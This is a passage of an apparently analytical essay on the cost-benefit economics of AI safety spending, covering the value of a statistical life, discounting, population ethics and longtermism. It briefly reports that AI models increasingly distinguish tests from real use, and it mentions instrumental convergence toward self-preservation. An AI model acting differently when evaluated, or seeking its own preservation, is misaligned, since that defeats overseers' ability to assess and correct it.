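Each country may also be waiting for others to pay. A $5 billion project that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 340 expected American lives, worth $3.4 billion at a VSL of $10 million. The European Union has about 450 million people and a VSL about half as large, so the project is worth $2.25 billion there. The combined benefit exceeds the cost, but neither would pay for the project alone, and each would prefer the other to pay. The problem can be worse with AI. Chevalier warns that if the United States slows its own development, other countries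 may take bigger risks to catch up.

But free riding doesn't explain the gap Chevalier found in the United States. She divided American spending by American lives, so even a government that cared only about Americans should have spent up to the full VSL, unless it expected others to do the work, and others were doing little. Europe's Hera mission, which will inspect DART's target, cost about $398 million, and Chevalier estimates that European spending per person is at most about half of America's. Since European incomes and VSLs are also about half as large, Europe and the United States seem to underspend to a similar degree. Free riding better explains why many other countries spend almost nothing.

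Finally, people can't buy protection from extinction in a market. A woman who would gladly pay $1,000 for a slightly safer world could give it to a research group, but her own risk would fall by an amount too small to notice. If she keeps the money, her spending looks the same as that of someone who doesn't care. She can pay effectively only through a tax that everyone pays, and only if her government offers one.

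These explanations lead to different predictions, so researchers could in principle tell them apart.

| Why spending is low | If people learn how large the risk is | If other countries agree to pay too | If citizens hold a binding vote on a tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| People value prevention little | No change | No change | The tax fails |
| They underestimate small probabilities | Spending rises | Little change | It passes once voters understand the risk |
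| Each country waits for the others | No change | Spending rises | It passes if other countries pay too |
| No market sells the good | No change | Little change | It passes |

The binding vote would be the most useful test, particularly if only some voters got clear information about the risk first. The closest existing evidence on the effect of information is Coleman and colleagues' training experiment, which didn't change people's priorities. That counts a little against the second explanation, but the participants weren't deciding how to spend real money.

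NASA's budget for near-Earth objects shows why we shouldn't infer too much from a single year's spending. In 2005 Congress ordered the agency to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or wider by 2020, but provided very little money to do it. The budget later grew by more than 4,000% in ten years, according to a 2019 article that Chevalier cites. The danger from these objects can't have changed much in that time, and it is hard to believe that Americans came to value their lives 40 times as highly. An economist who compared spending per life saved at the start and end of the decade would mostly have been measuring a change in politics.

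People may also spend little on AI safety because they doubt that the spending would work. DART showed that a spacecraft can move an asteroid, but nobody has run a comparable test of safety methods on a superintelligence. A country could therefore value its citizens' lives at $10 million each and still reasonably refuse to fund a programme it expects to fail.

### People who are absent from every market

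Better data could settle some of these questions about adults, but not about people who take no part in the choices. US law bars anyone under 18 from many dangerous jobs, so wage studies contain almost no information about how much pay children would accept for taking a risk. Parents buy car seats and smoke alarms, but those purchases depend on the parents' income and worries, so they don't measure how much children value their own lives.

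People who aren't born yet have never bought anything, and if humanity goes extinct, those who would have been born later never will. Animals have no money. Both groups' recorded willingness to pay is therefore zero, however much they stand to lose. A researcher might correct for workers who misjudge their risks, but she can't do the same here because there is no behaviour to correct.

Even the prices of long-term bonds, which concern the distant future, are set by people trading now. A 30-year Treasury bond sold today will mature when a two-year-old is 32. She may help repay it through her taxes, but she had no say in its interest rate.

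## Do values for small, known risks apply to human extinction?

The value of a statistical life (VSL) estimated from wage studies could be wrong for an AI catastrophe for any of three reasons. The workers in those studies face a small risk of death, few of them die, and accident records show roughly how large the risk is. An AI catastrophe might be much more likely than a fatal accident at work, it could kill everyone at once, and there are no records of one.

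### Large risks

*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) shows that applying the VSL to whole lives instead of small risks gives a total that nobody could pay. At $9 million to $10 million each, the lives of all Americans come to about $3,000 trillion, while the US economy's output over the next 40 years has a present value of about $800 trillion.

Jones's formula for satisfaction, 7 − 1/c, shows what happens as a risk grows. Let 1 stand for a typical American's lifetime consumption, which Martin and Pindyck put at about $1.6 million. She has 6 units of satisfaction if she lives and none if she dies. To remove a risk of death p, she would pay at most the fraction x of her wealth that leaves her as well off as before:

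7 − 1/(1 − x) = 6(1 − p), which gives x = 6p/(1 + 6p)

To accept a new risk p, she would need her wealth to rise by at least the fraction y:

(1 − p)(7 − 1/(1 + y)) = 6, which gives y = 6p/(1 − 7p)

| Risk of death | Most she would pay to remove it | Implied VSL | Least she would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $959 | $9.6 million | $961 |
| 1% | $90,600 | $9.1 million | $103,000 |
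| 5% | $369,000 | $7.4 million | $738,000 |
| 10% | $600,000 | $6.0 million | $3.2 million |
| 50% | $1.2 million | $2.4 million | No amount is enough |

For a 1-in-10,000 risk, the amount she would pay to avoid it is almost the same as the amount she would accept to bear it. As the risk grows, the amount she would pay levels off, because she can't pay more than she has. She would give up only six-sevenths of her wealth even to escape certain death, since by this formula living on less than a seventh of it is worse than death. The amount she would accept has no such limit, and because her satisfaction can't exceed 7, no sum can make up for a risk above one in seven. If the public has a right to be safe, a laboratory that imposes a 5% risk owes each person twice what she would have paid to avoid it.

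A high starting risk can also increase what people would pay to reduce it. Someone with a 50% chance of dying would pay about twice as much for a small cut in that risk as someone with almost no risk, because money is no use to her if she dies. John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser called this the "dead anyway" effect. It is weaker for people who want to leave money to their children, but that exception would not apply to extinction, because the children would die too.

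At the 1% risk in Jones's baseline, the correction lowers what she would pay by only about 6%, and his spending model already allows for people becoming poorer as they pay. The correction hardly changes the value of Shulman and Thornley's risk reductions, which are a fraction of a percentage point. It is much larger in Gan's scenario, where the risk falls from 75% to 51%. At the usual VSL, that reduction is worth $2.4 million a person, but by Jones's formula she would pay about $1.2 million, or three-quarters of everything she has. That is still far more than the AI services she gives up might be worth.

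### Losing everyone and losing each person

Chevalier points out that Jones has to assume losing all human life is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual losses. There are reasons to think it is worse.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines a man who learns that the world will end 30 days after his own peaceful death. The man's life is no shorter, yet Scheffler expects that he would be deeply distressed and see less point in much of what he does, such as searching for a cancer cure that is decades away. People care about things they expect to outlast them, including their languages, their towns and their unfinished work. Wage studies can't measure this concern, because those things survive when a worker dies in a factory.

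A mother who dies from a small, known risk leaves her children behind, but extinction would kill them too. She would surely pay to prevent that, but Jones's total already includes each child at the same value as an adult. If her payment reflects concern for the children's own welfare, adding it would count them twice. The total omits the loss of a language or of a project that took three centuries.

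On the other side, a woman who dies along with everyone else loses no more years than if she had died alone, and no one is left to grieve for her. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that if we ask what could be justified to each individual, extinction is wrong because of the deaths and distress of people who exist, and the loss of civilisation adds nothing by itself. Most respondents in Schubert and colleagues' surveys seemed to agree until a prompt made them think about the long-term future.

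Chevalier notes that philosophers disagree about whether extinction is bad, and cites a 2023 chapter by Torbjörn Tännsjö, *Does It Matter if We Go Extinct?* The question is easier to take seriously if we separate the absence of people after extinction from the way they disappeared. Suppose everyone chose not to have children and the last person died at 95. Someone might see nothing bad in that and still pay a great deal to stop an AI from killing 8 billion people next year. To deny that those deaths matter, she would have to think that most lives aren't worth living, which would also commit her to objecting to ordinary safety measures such as seat belts.

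The two main calculations depend on this question to different degrees. With the units corrected, the first dollar of safety spending in Jones's baseline returns 42 cents, so spending would be worthwhile only if extinction were at least 2.4 times as bad as the sum of the deaths. That is possible if people care enough about what outlasts them, but no one has measured how much they care. Shulman and Thornley's package passes their cautious test if a death in a global catastrophe counts for at least 62% of an ordinary death. With their preferred inputs, the package passes even if it counts for only 5%.

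### Weitzman's dismal theorem

So far the worst outcome has had a definite cost. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some catastrophes the expected cost has no limit, which would leave cost-benefit analysis with nothing to compare. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proves a result that became known as the dismal theorem. A simplified version goes like this:

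1. An extra dollar matters more to someone who is poor. In Jones's spending model, a person who consumes a tenth as much values it 100 times as highly, and a person who consumes a hundredth as much values it 10,000 times as highly.
2. To find what an extra dollar in the future is worth today, multiply its value in each possible future by the chance of that future, and add up the results. Economists call the total expected marginal utility.
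3. Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth, a 0.001% chance that it falls to a hundredth, and so on, with each step a thousand times less likely than the last. These disasters add 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, for a total of about 1.1.
4. Now suppose each step is only ten times less likely than the last. The disasters add 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the total grows without limit.

The probabilities in the last step have a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes remain fairly likely compared with merely bad ones. Weitzman's fat tails shrink even more slowly, which makes the total infinite for any constant rate at which extra money loses value, not just the rate in Jones's model. A dollar guaranteed to reach the worst futures would be worth more than any sum today, so the analysis would imply that people should give up almost everything they have to provide it.

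Weitzman thinks tails like this are normal for catastrophes, because nobody has seen enough of them to learn how bad they can get. An analyst who has to estimate from a few observations how widely outcomes vary must allow for the chance that they vary much more than they appear to, and so can't rule out extremes that could be ruled out if the variation were known. For climate change, Weitzman combined 22 studies of how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide and allowed for gases that warming would release from thawing soils. He estimated a 5% chance that temperatures eventually rise by more than 10°C and a 1% chance that they rise by more than 20°C, and called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

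Weitzman makes the total finite again by limiting how bad the outcome can be. He uses something like a VSL for civilisation, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own extinction. The answer then depends heavily on this rate, which he presumes is very large.

William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, thought the theorem applied more narrowly. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepts that the choice of probability distribution is important but concludes that the theorem's necessary conditions exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. These conditions concern both the structure of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk (Nordhaus, 2010). The tail has to be fat enough, and the harm has to keep growing as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the expected loss is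 finite and the usual methods work. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

Extinction by AI doesn't meet the second condition in Jones's model, because he gives death a satisfaction of zero and allows nothing worse. His estimates are therefore finite, as are Shulman and Thornley's, which multiply a number of deaths by a VSL. Neither calculation includes an AI that keeps people alive in misery, which could be worse than death. But limiting the loss means assuming a value for preventing extinction, which is what the analyst was trying to estimate.

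Weitzman also argues that a simulation's average shouldn't be trusted unless the simulation includes extreme cases. Jones caps the risk at 2% in his main simulations, and with the units corrected, the first dollar of safety spending returns 52 cents on average. In his alternative simulations, where the risk can reach 10%, the average return is about $2.60. The range he chose for the risk therefore determines whether spending is worthwhile.

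### More than one catastrophe

A government that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe also has to worry about pandemics and nuclear war. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that it can be a mistake to evaluate each prevention project separately and fund all those whose benefits exceed their costs.

Their simplest example has two catastrophes, each certain to halve future consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Satisfaction in each period is −1/c, where c is consumption, so the best policy is the one with total satisfaction closest to zero.

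| Policy | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society would pay up to 40% of its consumption to prevent either of two catastrophes while the other remains. Preventing each one costs 35%, so each project passes the usual cost-benefit test, yet society should choose just one. Paying for the first makes people poorer, so giving up another 35% would hurt them more than preventing the second catastrophe would help. They would pay at most 60% to prevent both, less than the 80% they would get by adding the two separate values.

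In the example, the second catastrophe also has an effect that raises the value of preventing the first. People would pay 33% to prevent a catastrophe if it were the only one, but 40% if the other were also coming, because they would expect to be poorer, so each further loss would hurt more. An analyst who studies one threat by itself would miss both effects.

This matters even for small catastrophes if there are enough of them. Suppose society would pay 2% of its consumption to prevent each of many threats, and each costs 1.5% to prevent. In Martin and Pindyck's model, society should prevent only 17 of them if extra money loses value at the rate Jones uses. If it loses value faster, the number falls to nine or six. A government also shouldn't always begin with the worst threat. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) describes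 a case with seven catastrophes, each worth preventing on its own, in which the best policy prevents five. That policy leaves out climate change, the most damaging of the seven, because the example treats it as relatively unlikely.

All of these catastrophes make people poorer but kill nobody. In their later paper, Martin and Pindyck account for deaths by using the VSL to convert them into lost consumption. If a life is worth seven times lifetime consumption, and extra consumption matters less the more a person already has, as in Jones's model, one person's death is as bad as an 88% cut in her consumption. Under the same assumptions, a pandemic that kills 5% of people is as bad as everyone losing 26% of their consumption.

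Martin and Pindyck's main estimates suggest that Americans should be willing to permanently give up about 10% of their consumption to eliminate pandemics, if one arrives every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of people. About two-fifths of that 10% comes from the background risk of economic crises. If pandemics are twice as frequent, the figure is 18%, although that calculation also assumes a different pattern of crises. They accept that the value of a statistical life probably overstates what society would pay when so many lives are at stake. But even when they use less than half their usual value of life, the figure is 4% to 9%, or $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year. The budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion in 2018.

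The later paper doesn't cover extinction, because each pandemic in it kills only a fraction of the people alive, so the population never reaches zero. *Existential Risk and Pandemic Preparedness Spending*, an undergraduate thesis (Houlden, 2021), adds a small chance that a pandemic ends humanity. With Houlden's best-guess inputs, this raises what society would pay to eliminate pandemics by only 6% to 10%, and the result depends heavily on inputs that he calls subjective.

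Risks of extinction also combine differently from risks of poverty. Suppose AI and an engineered virus each have an independent 10% chance of killing everyone, so humanity has an 81% chance of surviving both. Removing one risk raises that chance by 9 points, to 90%, and removing the other then raises it by 10 points. Removing the second risk does slightly more good because removing the first makes people more likely to be alive to benefit. But people also become poorer as they pay to remove each risk.

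How much this matters depends on the size of the budget. If AI safety spending were 15.8% of GDP, Jones's original baseline figure, nobody could judge it without knowing what else the country was paying for. A budget of $10 billion is about 0.03% of US GDP, and the usual test works well at that scale.

### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Experts' estimates of AI risk differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

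Surveys of larger groups give less extreme answers. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, but 10% when the question specified that the cause was people's inability to control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes also gave a median of 5% for extinction by AI this century. Strangely, 15 years of rapid progress left the figure unchanged. Some people may say 5% when they mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

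The best-known comparison of specialists with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction before 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 12% among the specialists and 2% among the superforecasters. Neither group has a record of predicting extinctions, and both the survey and the tournament are old for a field that changes this fast.

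Field tried to find out why experts disagree. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, mostly from academic researchers. Their opinions fell into two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees future systems as agents that people might not be able to control. Of those who replied, 35% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to worry about. Yet 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many of the sceptics therefore don't dismiss the problem entirely.

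The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would have reason to seek things like self-preservation. Field suspects that better knowledge would raise concern, but people who are already worried may instead be the ones who read about safety. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it included only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme.

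Evidence may not settle the argument soon. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests before release could miss dangerous abilities. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, since acting early may lock in measures that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed.

A planner who maximises expected value would combine the estimates into one probability, and the method of combining them can decide whether spending is worthwhile. If all of the danger falls within Jones's ten-year period, an assumption that favours spending, the ordinary average of the medians (0.38%, 3% and 5%) is 2.8%. That is just above the 2.4% at which spending becomes worthwhile in his baseline with the units corrected. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which a single very high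 guess can't dominate as easily. It gives 1.8%, which is below the threshold. Including Yampolskiy's 99% with a weight of 5% would add almost five percentage points to the ordinary average.

Many people also dislike not knowing the odds. They would rather bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, even if they can choose which colour to bet on. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. An ambiguity-averse planner would give extra weight to the higher estimates of AI risk. If she puts 80% of the weight on a 5% risk and 20% on a 0.38% risk, she acts as if the risk were 4.1%, and the first dollar of safety spending returns about $1.70. But the effectiveness of the research is just as uncertain. If she is equally pessimistic about that and puts 80% of the weight on the research achieving nothing, the same dollar returns about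 34 cents. Ambiguity aversion therefore doesn't automatically favour spending more.

The case for a small budget depends much less on these disagreements. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI safety would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is right and only a tenth of that risk falls in the next decade, the money would have to remove about 4% of the decade's risk. LeCun would still reject it, but most of the people in these surveys could support it without agreeing on the probability. They would need more agreement to support the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that Jones recommends, because at that scale a government has to decide whose estimate to believe.

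## How much do future people change the answer?

Jones's main results give no weight to people born in the future. In one further case, he adds one future person for every living one and values each future life at twice that of an average living American, who is about 40 and has already lived half of her life. The best share of GDP to spend on AI safety then rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. Across his simulations, the average best share rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the proportion of runs in which it is best to spend nothing falls from 33% to 15%.

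Jones's formula values a living person's remaining life at 122 years of consumption. The 29.5% comes from replacing 122 with 122 + 325n, where n is the number of future people who count for each living one. The 325 is twice the 180 years that Jones starts from for a 40-year-old, discounted for ten years at 1%. Jones stops at n = 1. The other figures in this table come from putting larger values of n into his formula and are not his own. The last column corrects the formula's units, which count ten years of costs as one.

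| Future people counted per living person | Best share of GDP, Jones's formula | Best share with the units corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 49% | 27% |
| 100 | 68% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 68% |

Future people matter more once the units are right, because counting them determines whether any spending is worthwhile. Counting one future person for each living one raises the return on the first dollar of safety spending from 42 cents to $1.55. That dollar breaks even at about half a future person for each living one. In a stable population with 80-year lifespans, about that many people are born in 41 years. Someone who cares as much about them as about people alive today should therefore support some spending even at Jones's baseline risk of 1%.

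After that, the share rises slowly. Counting ten times as many people adds only about 20 percentage points, because the first dollars remove the most risk and people become poorer as they pay.

### Discounting a life

The Ramsey rule, which linked interest rates to growth, also shows why an analyst might count a future benefit for less than a present one. It helps to split impatience from the risk of extinction:

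r = δ + h + γ·g

Here r is the discount rate, δ is pure impatience and h is the yearly chance that humanity ends. As before, g is growth in consumption per person and γ is how fast extra consumption loses value. If δ is 1%, h is 0.1%, γ is 2 and g is 2% a year, the discount rate is 5.1%.

Most of that 5.1% comes from growth, which is a reason to discount future dollars but not future lives. An extra dollar does less for someone four times as rich as we are, but her death would be no smaller a loss, and she would pay much more than we would to avoid it. In Jones's model, when consumption grows by 2% a year, the value of a statistical life (VSL) grows by a little over 4%, which cancels the growth term. An analyst who keeps the VSL at today's $10 million and discounts it at the full 5.1% therefore greatly undervalues future lives.

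The choice of rate has a huge effect over long periods. The table shows what saving a $10 million life in 100 or 500 years is worth today. It also gives a rough figure for n, assuming a stable population and 80-year lives, and the resulting best share of GDP under Jones's formula with the units corrected.

| Discount rate | Life saved in 100 years | Life saved in 500 years | Future people counted per living person | Best share of GDP |
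|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $9.0 million | $6.1 million | 12.5 | 29% |
| 2% | $1.4 million | $500 | 0.6 | 1.3% |
| 7% | $11,500 | Two-millionths of a cent | 0.2 | 0% |

At a discount rate of 7% a year, the lives of 8 billion people 500 years from now are together worth about $160 today. Few people would defend that figure. But governments base their discount rates partly on people's impatience about their own money, and many people would defend some of that impatience.

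Whether impatience should apply to other people's lives is a moral question. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, hold that an event's moral importance does not depend on when it happens. If they are right, δ should be zero, and the chance of extinction is the only remaining reason to discount future lives.

### Does fear of extinction make people impatient?

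*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) studies that remaining term. In its model, a person has a yearly chance m of dying and humanity has a yearly chance M of going extinct. If she cares only about herself, she weights next year's consumption at (1 − M)(1 − m) times this year's, and both risks matter to her in the same way. If she cares about her descendants as much as herself, and each generation replaces the last, the weight is 1 − M. Her own death matters less to her plans because her children can enjoy what she saved, but extinction would kill them too.

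Suppose this second woman learns that the yearly risk of extinction is 1% instead of 0.1%. A benefit 50 years away now counts for 61% of its full value, down from 95%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that greater danger makes people less willing to invest in preventing extinction, which makes extinction even more likely.

The conclusion is too strong for safety spending that works. People in the model cannot choose to prevent the risk, and Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will lower it. In Jones's model, people can make that choice, and doubling the risk raises the best share of GDP to spend on safety from 15.8% to 23.2%. The paradox applies to dangers that the spending leaves in place. If a pandemic is likely to kill everyone in 2060, preventing an AI catastrophe in 2035 would probably add only 25 years.

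### Is it a loss never to exist?

A discount rate determines how much a future life counts only if that life counts at all. On the total view in population ethics, the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare across everyone who ever lives, so an extra happy person makes the world better and preventing billions of happy lives is an enormous loss. Many philosophers reject this view because it implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members flourish. But Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey in which respondents tended to share the view's starting point, judging that creating happy people is good.

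On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. If AI kills everyone in 2035, a girl who would have been born in 2050 never exists, so her absence is not worse for anyone. On this view, the only loss is the lives of the people alive in 2035.

This view has trouble with people who will exist. Suppose a government lets companies release AI systems that leave everyone poorer and less free in 2150. As Crespi argued of policies in general, the release changes who is born, so none of the people alive in 2150 would have existed under a more cautious policy. If their lives are still worth living, the release made none of them worse off. Most of us still think the government did something wrong. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

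One response is to compare how well people would live under each policy, even though they would be different people. If the same number would live either way, the better policy is the one under which they live better. Under this same-number rule, the reckless release is the worse policy. But the rule doesn't apply to extinction, where one policy leads to billions of future people and the other to none. Someone can therefore accept the rule and still believe that never existing is no loss.

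Jones's values show how much the choice matters. Suppose there would be ten future people for each person alive today. One safety programme cuts the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point. Another leaves that risk unchanged but makes every later life 1% better, perhaps by preventing a permanent AI-run police state. The benefits below are in years of consumption for each person alive today.

| View | Cutting extinction risk by 1 point | Making every later life 1% better |
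|---|---|---|
| Total view | 33.7 | 32.5 |
| Same-number rule, with no loss in never existing | 1.2 | 32.5 |
| Strict person-affecting view | 1.2 | Close to 0 |

The two programmes are about equally good on the total view. On the same-number rule, the second is 27 times as valuable as the first, so someone who doesn't think it matters whether future people exist may still have strong reasons to care about what kind of world AI leaves behind. All three views count the deaths of people alive today, so the first programme never falls below 1.2.

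Elizabeth Finneron-Burns is a contractualist. Instead of adding up benefits, she asks whether anyone affected by an act could reasonably object to the principle that allows it. A person who never exists can't object to anything, so safety that prevents extinction is owed only to the living. Contractualists can also accept a duty to protect later generations from a bad life, because the people who do live in 2150 could object to having one.

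Some critics reply that contractualism itself does not rule out a claim to be brought into existence. They may be right, but it is hard to know how to treat such claims, because if every possible person has one, parents who stop at two children have turned down the claims of all the other children they could have had.

A planner who can't decide between these views might weight each by its chance of being right. Suppose she gives the total view a 10% chance and would count 100 future people per living person if it were right. She could then count ten future people per living person and spend 27% of GDP. This method nearly always favours the total view, because that view can count far more future people than its rivals.

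### The longtermist case

Counting future people can make the estimated value of AI safety spending very large. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a total utilitarian should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the more general claim that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. They make the argument using the total view, but think it also holds under several other views about population.

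The analysis starts with how long humanity might last. A mammal species typically lasts about a million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. The analysis then uses existing estimates of how many people could live in different futures, with and without conscious digital minds.

| Where people live | Future lives without digital minds | Future lives with digital minds |
|---|---|---|
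| Earth, for a million years | 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

Greaves and MacAskill base their argument on the expected number of future lives, which pessimism reduces relatively little. A 50% chance of no future people only halves that number, but a 1% chance of a trillion people a century for 100 million years makes the smallest figure in the table about 100 times larger.

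Bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, so Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI safety could instead save 2.5 million people. If extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives, spending the money on AI safety would save more lives in expectation as long as it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 40 million. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis for Americans, the spending would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000 to be worthwhile.

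Still, that comparison justifies only an initial budget. Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* argues that the standard arguments establish a minimal form of longtermism, and that a gap remains between this and more expansive forms. The best $10 billion of AI safety spending might easily do more good than the same money spent on bednets, while the next trillion dollars might achieve almost nothing.

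### What if the danger never ends?

The longtermist case assumes that people who survive AI will probably have a long future. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this in *High risk, low reward*. Many people who worry about extinction think the risk this century is very high, perhaps 20%. Thorstad accepts that figure for the sake of argument and shows that if the risk stays that high, preventing extinction now is worth much less than they think.

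His simplest model gives every century the same value and the same risk. With a 20% risk, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the first century, a 64% chance of surviving the first two, and so on. These chances add up to an expected four centuries. If humanity survives this century, it can expect five, counting this one.

1. At a 20% risk, the expected future is 0.8 × 5 = 4 centuries.
2. Halving this century's risk to 10% makes it 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 centuries, a gain of half a century.
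3. If the risk were 2% in every century, surviving this one would be worth 50 centuries. Halving this century's risk would raise the expected future from 0.98 × 50 = 49 centuries to 0.99 × 50 = 49.5, again a gain of half a century.

Removing a given fraction of this century's extinction risk is therefore worth that fraction of a century, however high the risk is. But removing a given number of percentage points, for example by preventing one cause of extinction, is worth less when the total risk is higher, so people who are more worried about extinction in general have less reason to value it. One percentage point is worth half a century if the total risk is 2%, but only five years if it is 20%.

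Making later centuries better adds less to the value of reducing risk than one might expect. Suppose the value of a century grows in proportion to time, so the tenth century from now is ten times as valuable as this one. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only half as much as the present century. Under the simple model, where every century has equal value, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only about 56% of one century.

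The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the same cut is worth 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts 50, only a tenth of a century. Spending a lot to survive this century makes more sense if the danger will soon pass, because otherwise humanity will probably die out in a later century anyway.

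One argument that the danger will fall comes from an early version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper on growth and risk, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. As people get richer, they care less about extra consumption and more about staying alive, so they should spend more on safety until the risk almost disappears. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments available but doubts it for several reasons. In the model, consumption causes the danger, whereas the risks that worry most people come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, though each country would rather leave the cost to others. And some safety technology is itself dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one toward it.

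Thorstad mentions that the danger might fall because a powerful AI system could control the other risks, but he says the question is too large for his paper. This is a serious omission for AI safety. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that superintelligence is a danger people may have to pass through only once, unlike asteroids, which threaten them every year. Superintelligence may also turn out to be impossible, in which case it was never a danger. An earlier post by the same author, *Space settlement and the time of perils*, adds that if people lived on many worlds, only a few settlements would have to survive, though it accepts that expanding into space could create worse risks.

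The later post also argues against using one fixed rate for extinction. The Stern Review, a British government study of climate change, used a risk of 0.1% a year. If that rate held, humanity would have less than a 1-in-22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, the chance is 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally believable should average the chances of survival, which gives about 18%. Over long periods, nearly all of that average comes from the lower rate, because the chance of survival at the higher rate is close to zero.

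The post puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. If surviving AI brought a 5% chance of another million years, survival would be worth at least 500 centuries on average, and one percentage point of extinction risk would be worth five centuries instead of five years. When a commenter asked why 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that it was a subjective judgement. At 0.5%, the same percentage point would be worth about half a century, and nobody has a good way to choose between these numbers.

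Even if Thorstad is right about persistent risk, counting future people could still justify a great deal of spending. If the population stays stable for five more centuries, about six people will be born for each person alive today. If each of them counts fully, Jones's formula, with the units corrected, gives spending of 22% of GDP. Thorstad's argument defeats the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value, but a government can justify a safety budget without that claim.

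### Small chances of enormous gains

The expected number of future lives depends mostly on the most extreme future that anyone takes seriously. A 0.01% chance that people fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁴ would then save 100 million lives in expectation, so it would be better than saving a million people for certain. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for this willingness to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vast one. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument may depend on how they treat very small probabilities.

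A simple reply is to ignore very small chances, such as anything below one in a million. But if a factory exposes 10 million people to a 1-in-2-million risk of death each, we would ignore every one of those risks, even though about five people would die. Another option is to cap the value of extra lives, much as Jones's model caps satisfaction from consumption. A cap keeps the huge populations that might someday live across galaxies from outweighing everything else, but someone has to choose the cap, and that choice then determines the budget.

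AI safety depends less on tiny probabilities than this example does. A government that spends billions might lower the risk by one in a thousand or one in a million, and people wear seat belts for smaller reductions than that. Only the size of the future is as speculative as in the example. Even if we leave out other planets and digital minds and count only the 100 trillion lives on Earth, there are 12,500 future people for each person alive. That is enough to put recommended spending at 84% of GDP under Jones's formula, even with the units corrected.

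### What would voters accept?

If the absence of future generations is an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice by the living is worth a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. For example, an average American who now consumes $56,000 a year would live on about $9,000 a year for a decade, with the other 84% going to AI safety, to remove a risk of half a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley think this kind of conclusion makes the longtermist argument useless as a guide for democratic governments.

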